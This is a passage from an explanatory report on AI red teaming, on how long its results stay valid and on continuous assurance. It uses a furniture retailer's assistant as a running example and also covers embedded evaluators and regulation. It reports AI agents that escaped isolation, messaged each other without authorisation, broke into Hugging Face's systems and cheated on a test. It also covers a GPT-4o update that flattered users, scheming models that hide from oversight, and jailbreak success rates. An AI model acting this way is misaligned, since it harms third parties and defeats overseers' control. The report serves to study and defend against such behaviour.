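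Apollo's terms go further. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Unusually, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, so this restriction could matter a great deal. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal but not the statement.

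Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the released models behaved well and an internal one behaved badly, the public report would contain only the good results. The Safety and Security Committee, which has some authority over OpenAI, would get the full version. But a clean public report would not be evidence about the internal model.

Omissions from a report are harder to interpret when they aren't marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four developers, and METR could disclose only the non-public information they approved. Charnock and colleagues note that METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

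They also discuss a clause that would let a developer stop publication altogether. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make favourable reports less informative. If half of all assessments were unfavourable and developers blocked four in five of those, 83 percent of the published reports would be favourable. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers can't block evaluators' findings.

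### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Evaluators who work in a developer's office may overhear conversations about unreleased products or learn how its engineers solve problems. The developer can limit this by seating them away from unrelated work and restricting what they take off site. It can also ask for a *cooling-off period*, during which an evaluator may not join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict rules could pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

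These protections can also weaken an assessment. A developer that controls its evaluators' notes may learn what they suspect before they finish investigating. If it escorts them everywhere, employees may be reluctant to speak openly.

Legal risk is harder to manage. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create documents that its opponents can use in court, while a competitor that refuses them avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling demands for such documents, but they accept that developers will bear much of the risk. This disadvantage to willing developers is an argument for requiring assessments of every developer, although the paper is mainly about voluntary ones.

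### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

Working in the same office for months could also make evaluators less independent. They might soften a report because they like the staff or hope to be hired. They might also come to share their hosts' blind spots. In the worked case, if an embedded team with full access came to overlook the same kinds of flaws as the internal team but was otherwise just as good, it would leave 9 flaws unfound instead of 5.4.

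Money can create similar problems. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's role is less clearly independent because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the work to contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo sells software that monitors AI coding agents. It will now also judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't show that the findings will be biased. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

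Evaluators could also rotate, so that nobody stays with one developer for too long. But new evaluators need time to learn the systems, and few people are qualified. In May, Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year. Teams of six at five developers would require 30 specialists, and rotation would require more. Where rotation isn't feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators from outside the developer review the embedded team's findings from time to time. This needs fewer people, though the reviewers would still depend on the embedded team to notice what was worth reporting.

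### The comparison with resident inspectors

Other industries already have inspectors who work permanently on site. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each power plant. Federal bank examiners are continuously present at US institutions with more than 500 billion dollars in assets. American meat companies can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

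These industries also have rules to keep inspectors from growing too close to the companies they inspect. American law, for example, bars certain senior bank examiners from paid work for a year with institutions they have supervised. Such rules show that lawmakers take the danger seriously, but not how often inspectors soften their findings or whether the rules prevent it. A regulator could test this by sending a visiting inspector to examine the same plant as the resident one, with the same access and time. If visitors regularly reported problems that residents had seen and dismissed, familiarity would be a likely explanation, whereas shared assumptions would be more likely if residents had never noticed the problems. AI developers could run the same comparison with their embedded evaluators.

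A bank can't refuse its resident examiners or choose which records they see, but OpenAI chose its evaluators and decides whether Transluce gets more access. It also approves the individual Transluce staff, which is less unusual, since countries must consent to the individual inspectors sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next assessment.

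## How long a red team result stays valid

Transluce's first report will describe the models it saw during six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI may have replaced some of them by the time anyone reads it. Every red team exercise has this problem because it is a *point-in-time assessment*, meaning its result describes one version of a system under the conditions of one period.

Suppose six months have passed since the furniture retailer's exercise. The supplier has updated the model twice. The retailer has let the assistant read delivery drivers' notes, customers have begun asking it whether a bookcase is safe around toddlers, and somebody has posted a new jailbreak on a forum. The testers' report still accurately describes the assistant in launch week, but it may no longer describe the one customers use.

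### Changes to the model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated test results before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it released the update. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

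The update combined several changes, including a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early view was that together they had weakened the part of training that limited sycophancy. The combined version therefore needs its own test, even when each change has done well separately.

Even a minor update can make an earlier result misleading. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian study, compares Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, using the same set of harmful aims. The table shows how often two kinds of automated attack succeeded.

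| Attack | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the model's replies | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| A single persuasive message | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The institute had switched to a newer attacker model before it tested Fable 5.1, so part of the rise may come from the attacker. But a generally stronger attacker should have helped with both kinds of attack, and the rise is far steeper for persuasion. The adaptive attacks also benefited because Fable 5.1 replied to 76 percent of those attempts, compared with 56 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 probably did become easier to persuade, but by an uncertain amount.

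This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic tested whether the models would help with cyberattacks, and the Italian study found that both almost always resisted requests to develop exploits or ransomware. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded 45.6 percent of the time. A developer that repeated only the cyber tests after this update would have concluded that little had changed.

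Part of a red team result can also go out of date because the model has improved. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks in two versions of the Grok model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. With guidance from experts, they found ten that worked for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many on the newer version as on the older one, or more.

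### Changes around the model

A model can behave very differently without retraining. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on a difficult cybersecurity task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A test result from one setup could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for the other. The retailer rewrites its assistant's instructions for every sale, so it has reason to worry about smaller changes of the same kind.

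AISI lists several changes after release that call for new tests, including new tools (such as web search or links to other software), extra training for a particular field, and longer context windows, which let a model handle more text at once. New data sources also call for new tests. When the retailer's assistant starts to read drivers' notes, anyone who can write in them has a new route for prompt injection. The original results don't cover this route because the testers used the chat window and email.

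Testers can easily overlook memory because it builds up gradually. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. A tester who opens a new account for each conversation would never see this effect.

### Better attackers and new uses

A red team result can expire even if the system doesn't change. This happened to most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025. The weaknesses were already there, but once stronger attacks existed, the earlier figures were no longer a useful guide to the risk.

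The developer's own new model is sometimes the stronger adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a persistent model that got past restrictions where earlier models had stopped trying.

The time from a model's release to its first public jailbreak is an imperfect measure of how quickly attackers catch up, because it depends on what counts as a jailbreak. For Fable 5, that time was very short if we accept a hacker's claim to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputed. The measure also misses jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, which may be the most dangerous.

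New uses can change how much a known flaw matters. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Such advice had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery is a nuisance to someone who wants feedback on an essay, but it may be dangerous to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. If testers had rated sycophancy as a minor flaw in 2024, the rating could have been wrong by 2025 even if the model's replies had not changed.

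### A simple model of decay

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly results could go out of date. Suppose that changes serious enough to void a result arrive at random, at an average rate *r*. The chance that a result still holds after time *t* is the chance that no such change has arrived:

*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

If the retailer tests at regular intervals of length *T*, the average share of the time for which its latest result is valid is

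(1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>) / (*rT*)

The table uses a rate of 0.25 a month, or three changes a year.

| Time between tests | Chance that the result still holds just before the next test | Average share of the time it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 32% |
| Three months | 47% | 70% |
| One month | 78% | 88% |
| One week | 94% | 97% |

The rate is invented, but it isn't extreme. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If each had invalidated an earlier result, *r* would have been about 0.42 a month from those updates alone. The result of a yearly test would then have been valid about 20 percent of the time, and that of a monthly test about 82 percent. New tools, attacks and uses would lower these figures, while updates that didn't change the relevant behaviour would raise them.

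Real changes arrive unevenly because developers release new models and features together. They also rarely invalidate a whole result. Grok's update mattered more for biology than for other areas, and a new delivery tool at the retailer may not affect the findings about refunds. The retailer may not know about a change, since suppliers can update a model without describing everything they altered.

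Testing more often also costs money. If the retailer splits its five working days into 12 monthly exercises, each lasts a little over three hours, less than half the time AISI's expert needed to invent one attack. The retailer might therefore keep up with the easy flaws but find none of the hard ones.

The model's most serious omission is that a valid result can still be incomplete. "Valid" means only that nothing has changed enough to void the result, so a new test may miss the same flaws again. OpenAI could have run its April 2025 tests on the GPT-4o update every day for a month without measuring sycophancy, because none of them tracked it. The 88 percent in the table is therefore not the chance that a monthly tester knows about a given flaw.

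CSET lists changes to the red team itself among the reasons results vary over time. If the retailer hires new testers for each exercise, it can't tell whether a different result reflects a change in the assistant or the change of testers. Keeping the same testers lets it measure change more reliably, but they may keep missing the same flaws. A reasonable compromise is to have one team repeat a fixed set of tests and another look for new flaws.

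### What the final version can hide

Some tests start too late, because the risk arose earlier in training. Before a release, testers usually get the final *checkpoint* (a saved version of the model from one moment in its training) or one close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only these versions won't be enough to detect *scheming*, in which an AI pursues aims its developer didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities.

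Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing alarming while its developer is watching effectively, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might fail one of these conditions and reveal its tendency to scheme. Later training could then hide that tendency without removing it.

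The developer may contribute to this by accident. When its staff see alarming reasoning during training, they can add examples of better reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to produce reasoning that looks good rather than to stop scheming. Someone who examines only the final checkpoint cannot tell how many rounds there were.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice. It also plans to offer assessments of training runs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the case for earlier testing doesn't depend on scheming. When OpenAI gave staff limited access to its persistent model, they saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. The company suspended access, built new tests from those failures and added safeguards before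 restoring it. In the same month, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests without those safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The models ran as *agents*, which can take actions on a computer, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet.

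| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others, although OpenAI hasn't enabled communication between them |
| Late May | Agents gain unintended internet access, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 4 to 8 July | An internal service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
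| 13 to 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

METR, in its investigation with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

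OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. According to its July announcement (OpenAI, 2026), it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests and left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The test also ran without ChatGPT's usual instructions, the system that reviews agents' actions, and the monitors that read models' reasoning. That left the isolated environment as the main barrier. OpenAI had tested and validated it beforehand, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

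A red team exercise before release could not have prevented the activity in July. Most of it came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the prototype was not due for such an exercise. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. But an exercise on the finished product would have tested whether outsiders could misuse it with the safeguards on, while the danger in July came from the model's own actions during a test with the safeguards off.

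Testing during training would have had a better chance. OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on. But people at the company had noticed warning signs in late May, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what those signs meant. An earlier test would have helped only if its result had reached someone with the authority to stop the run.

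OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and the system may still miss an unfamiliar incident.

*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran its models without the usual safety monitoring during tests in which the models got into three companies' systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the tests developers publish before a release may not represent where they have actually used the model.

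OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

### Findings that last

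A successful attack often stays informative for longer than a null result, because the method that worked may also work on the next model. A null result is a good guide only while the model, its surroundings, the attackers and the uses all stay much the same.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code and online forums. They expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks, so they wrote new versions of the underlying methods. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on four leading models. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

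The same techniques produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or for the later Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the null result held across a change of model at both companies. This result is narrow because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell on newer models, especially within the same family. An old success rate will therefore often overstate the latest model's vulnerability to that attack, and it can't show how the model would handle a new one.

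*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports results for one attack before and after such a change. The researchers tested it in May 2026, told the affected developers, and later tried it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, where it was much less effective but still sometimes worked. The size of the drop is uncertain because, for one version of the attack, one automatic judge counted 8 percent of attempts as successful and another counted 50 percent.

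Repaired flaws are easy to recheck. After every update, the retailer can repeat the three conversations that exposed the address leak. OpenAI did something similar with its persistent model, recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A model may not misbehave in the same way twice, so testers should replay each case several times.

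How long a repair lasts depends on where the developer made it. The retailer fixed the address leak in ordinary code, by restricting the order lookup. The supplier can replace the model without removing that restriction, so the retailer mainly needs to test it again when someone changes the lookup or connects a new tool to customer records. If the supplier had instead trained the model not to reveal addresses, the retailer would need to check the repair after every model update.

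## What continuous assurance would require

Suppose a director of the furniture retailer asks today whether a customer could get a stranger's address out of the assistant. The report from launch week is too old to settle this. *Continuous assurance* means keeping the evidence for a safety claim current as the system and its surroundings change. With it, someone at the retailer could tell the director at any time which safety claims still have good evidence and what that evidence is.

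Repeating the launch-week exercise every month wouldn't provide continuous assurance. There would still be gaps between tests, and the same testers would keep missing the same flaws. Each exercise would also produce only a report on what the testers tried, and someone would still have to work out which claims it supports. CSET similarly says that even a well-scoped exercise is not equivalent to continuous risk monitoring.

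### The parts and the limits they address

| Part | Limit it addresses |
|---|---|
| A record of the exact system tested | A result describes one version, and people may not notice when that version is gone |
| A growing set of past attacks, rerun at every change | Updates can bring back old flaws |
| A list of changes that trigger fresh expert testing | Old attacks reveal little about new tools, data and uses |
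| Monitoring in use | No team can try everything in advance |
| Rewards and legal protection for outside finders | Internal testers lack some skills and share blind spots |
| Incident reports that alter the threat model | The threat model leaves things out |
| A written safety case whose claims lapse | Old results stay in circulation after they stop being valid |

The record has to include everything that affects the assistant's behaviour: the model's version, its instructions, its tools and their permissions, the data it reads and the filters around it. The retailer can't keep the record up to date alone, because only the supplier knows when the model changes. The retailer's contract should require the supplier to announce updates, or let the retailer stay on one version until it has tested the next.

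Regression tests take little human effort because a program can run them, but they need more repetition than people might expect. Suppose an update brings back the address leak, so that the old attack works 5 percent of the time. A single rerun would miss the leak 95 percent of the time. The retailer would need 59 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05.

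Regression tests can't show how the assistant will handle a tool that didn't exist when testers wrote the attacks, so the retailer needs a written list of changes that require new testing by people. There is some support for this approach in banking, where 38 percent of reported major incidents relate to IT changes, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar for officials and financial firms.

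A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on: the model can't do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. Different changes can undermine each argument. The claim that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack lapses when the model or its tools improve. The claim that filters would block such help can lapse without any change to the model if somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The claim that a model wouldn't misbehave on its own initiative needs new evidence after further training.

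A lapsed claim may still be true, but nobody is allowed to rely on it until someone renews the evidence. Each claim should have an expiry date as well as a list of events that end it, because the retailer won't hear about every event. For example, a criminal who finds a new jailbreak may keep it secret. The safety case should also state what happens after a lapse. If the plan is only for staff to look into it, the product will keep running on a claim that nobody can support.

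### A higher refund limit

At launch, the retailer's assistant could refund up to 100 dollars without human approval. The retailer now wants it to refund whole orders, up to 2,000 dollars. The safety case shows which claims the change affects.

| Claim | Evidence before the change | Status after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't get a stranger's address | Restricted order lookup; reruns of the three leaks | Lapses, because the new refund tool also reads customer records |
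| The assistant can't refund more than 100 dollars | A limit in the refund software | False |
| Dishonest customers are unlikely to get refunds | The null result from launch week | Lapses, because fraud now pays more |
| Honest customers get correct advice on returns | None, because the exercise left this out | Still unsupported |

The null result is also much weaker evidence of safety at the new limit. Even if we generously count all 400 launch-week conversations as independent fraud attempts, up to 0.75 percent of attempts could succeed. The average loss per attempt could therefore be as high as 15 dollars, compared with at most 75 cents at the old limit. To bring the bound back to 75 cents, the retailer would need about 8,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful.

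Before any customer gets the new feature, the retailer tests it on a private copy of its website. A program reruns each old attack many times. The former fraud investigator and the jailbreak specialist spend three days testing only refunds, and they obtain a refund for a sofa that was never returned. Engineers then change the refund software so that it pays more than 100 dollars only after the warehouse scans the returned item. They also restrict the refund tool to the logged-in customer's record, and the testers check both repairs.

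The retailer can now claim that nobody gets a refund of more than 100 dollars without a scanned return, and this claim doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The retailer checks it every week by comparing refunds with the warehouse's stock.

Two months later, four refunded sofas are missing from the warehouse. An employee has been scanning returns that never arrived. The original threat model excluded rogue employees, so the retailer adds them after the incident report. The claim about scanned returns is still true, but it no longer supports the broader claim that fraud is unlikely. The broader claim lapses, and the refund limit drops back to 100 dollars the same day. It stays there until a second person has to confirm each scan and testers have tried to get around the new rule. The claim about addresses remains in force because nothing it depends on has changed.

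The retailer can count sofas, but a developer of general-purpose models has no similar way to check a claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. The first clear evidence against that claim could be a disaster, so the developer has to rely more on tests and early signs of misuse.

### Testing every release

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes close to the regression tests described above, but for whole models. Gray Swan, which ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, runs its own tests on new models and publishes the results. By early December 2026 the tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. The table shows three of the newest reports. The two middle columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and the last column gives how often the model cheated on ordinary tasks.

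| Model | Date in November | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Readers can compare these rates because every model gets the same tests. But a new release is only one kind of change, and the table would stay the same if the retailer connected GPT-6.2 Sol to its refund software.

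Gray Swan gets new attacks from public contests. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages got a model to break its rules. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model in the ranking to 11.4 percent for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an average participant would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking the most resistant model, and about six for the least resistant.

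### Paying and protecting outside finders

A *bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It can attract people a developer would never have thought to hire, and who may not share its assumptions. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than a million dollars in prizes. Anthropic's earlier bounty for a universal jailbreak worked similarly.

Someone who finds a flaw after a 12-day contest ends needs a standing offer of a reward, or at least an address to report it to. Readers also can't interpret an unclaimed bounty without knowing how many people tried and for how long. Gray Swan's counts of people and messages help with this, though they don't show how skilled the participants were.

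People who find flaws also need to know that the developer won't sue them or close their accounts. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers who sign it not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Signatories normally can't delay publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. They must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, where possible, to versions with the fewest safeguards.

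This protects evaluators better than the contracts that required OpenAI's outside testers to get written approval before publishing. But it mainly benefits evaluators the developer has selected. It isn't clear that a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak without applying first could rely on it.

### Learning from incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In September, after Reuters reported an incident that OpenAI hadn't discussed publicly, the company said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to the news site CTech. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on many sources to collect cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It listed 44 cases by June 2026, and 25 of them involved both overreach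 and deception.

These counts can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble. A developer that looks harder and discloses more will also have a longer list. The cases are more useful one at a time, as additions to a threat model. If an agent at one company has misused a permission, every other company that grants that permission should test for the same misuse.

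Continuous assurance would require detailed incident reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what these reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. The EU Code calls for signatories to report the chain of events, the inputs involved, any safeguard failures and a root cause analysis. The Code also states that this information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident, so developers have to start keeping records before one happens.

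The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

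The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a short deadline can't make up for poor monitoring. In the Hugging Face incident, the security alert came on 19 July 2026, nine days after the break-in began. A five-day deadline from that alert would have fallen on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement.

### How European banks do it

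European financial firms have a longer tradition of testing under official supervision. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires the firms that regulators select to undergo *threat-led penetration testing* at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or hostile states that threaten the firm. A regulator can change the interval for a particular firm. Eurofi reports that about 80 banking groups had received notice by March 2026 that they must undergo this testing.

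The European Central Bank (ECB) explains in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) how it runs the tests for the largest banks. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how. Outside testers turn its findings into attack plans and carry them out against the bank's live systems. The bank's own defenders don't know about the test, so it also shows whether they notice the attack and respond well. Afterwards the two sides replay the attack together, and the bank writes a plan for repairs. Detailed rules that the European Union (2025) added later require the active phase to last at least 12 weeks.

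AI developers could copy several of these features. A threat model from an outside firm would be less likely to repeat the developer's assumptions. A secret test would show whether an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of early warnings before the Hugging Face incident, and an exercise that measures only whether the model complies wouldn't reveal such a failure.

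But the three-year interval is a poor model for AI. Twelve weeks of testing cover less than 8 percent of a three-year cycle. At the illustrative rate of three serious changes a year, if a company renewed its result every three years, the result would be valid about 11 percent of the time. Banks do more than this. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from the Austrian financial regulator, mentions testing all systems that support critical functions at least once a year. Even so, one speaker in Eurofi's summary said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now take days.

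At the end, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, not that the bank is secure. The ECB describes the purpose as learning, which a red team exercise can support.

### What current rules require

As of early December 2026, two sets of rules bear most directly on continuous assurance for advanced AI. One is the EU Code, which offers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The National Law Review confirms that the EU has postponed other parts of the act but not these duties.

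The other is Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later and covers only developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year. The state can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones.

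The table sorts the main duties by timing, with DORA for comparison.

| Rule | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assess risks and monitor models in use | Continuous |
| EU Code | Run lighter tests at points the developer has set in advance | Triggered |
| EU Code | Assess risks fully before a release, before a deliberate major change, and when the safety argument weakens | Triggered |
| EU Code | Report serious incidents | Triggered |
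| EU Code | Update the report on the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| SB 315 | Report before releasing a new or substantially modified model | Triggered |
| SB 315 | Report critical safety incidents | Triggered |
| SB 315 | Update the company's safety framework | Yearly |
| SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Yearly from 2028 |
| DORA | Test systems that support critical functions | At least yearly |
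| DORA | Undergo threat-led testing | At least every three years |

The EU Code comes closer to continuous assurance than the other two. Developers must report why they consider a model's risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions arises, if the model gets new tools or uses, after serious incidents, and when new developments cast doubt on earlier tests. The report is in effect a safety case whose claims can expire. CSET judged that this chapter of the Code goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

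But a lapse under the Code has limited consequences. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the cause is outside the model, such as a better attack, the developer only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". The developer also decides, at least at first, whether its explanation still holds. The rules leave out most companies that use AI. The Code's drafters assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, so they may cover the retailer's supplier but not the retailer.

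SB 315 imposes some duties only when particular events occur, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but its distinctive requirement is a periodic audit. Under the clause that Charnock and colleagues quote, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is different from attacking the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, describing a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended.

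Either description can be right, depending on what the company promises in its framework. If a developer has committed to repeating certain tests after every update, an auditor can check that it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found few commitments of this kind. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which would give an auditor little to check. The companies may write firmer promises before 2028. OpenAI, at least, endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

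### Cost

Fresh expert testing after every change would be too expensive for most companies. If the retailer changes its assistant 50 times a year and repeats the launch-week exercise each time, its three testers will need 750 working days between them. Most changes don't need fresh testing. Suppose six of the 50 meet the criteria for it, and each test takes the three testers one day. Those tests and one full exercise a year would take 33 working days, not counting monitoring and regression tests. The EU Code similarly lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

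The saving depends on the retailer recognising which changes matter. To check its judgment, it could choose one or two supposedly minor changes at random each year and test them fully.

Small companies could also share the work. In certain cases, DORA allows several banks that use the same technology provider to take part in one *pooled test*. Shops that use the same supplier's assistant could pool their tests of the parts they have in common, though each would still have to test its own refund software.

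### False alarms

Like the judge in an automated exercise, even a good monitor produces many false alarms if it watches everything. If customers hold 60,000 conversations with the assistant each month and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, staff would have to read about 600 false alarms. At the same error rate, a monitor that checks only the 1,500 refunds above 100 dollars would produce about 15. The narrower monitor will miss harm that doesn't involve a refund, so the retailer should add monitors for other actions it can't easily reverse, such as changing a delivery address.

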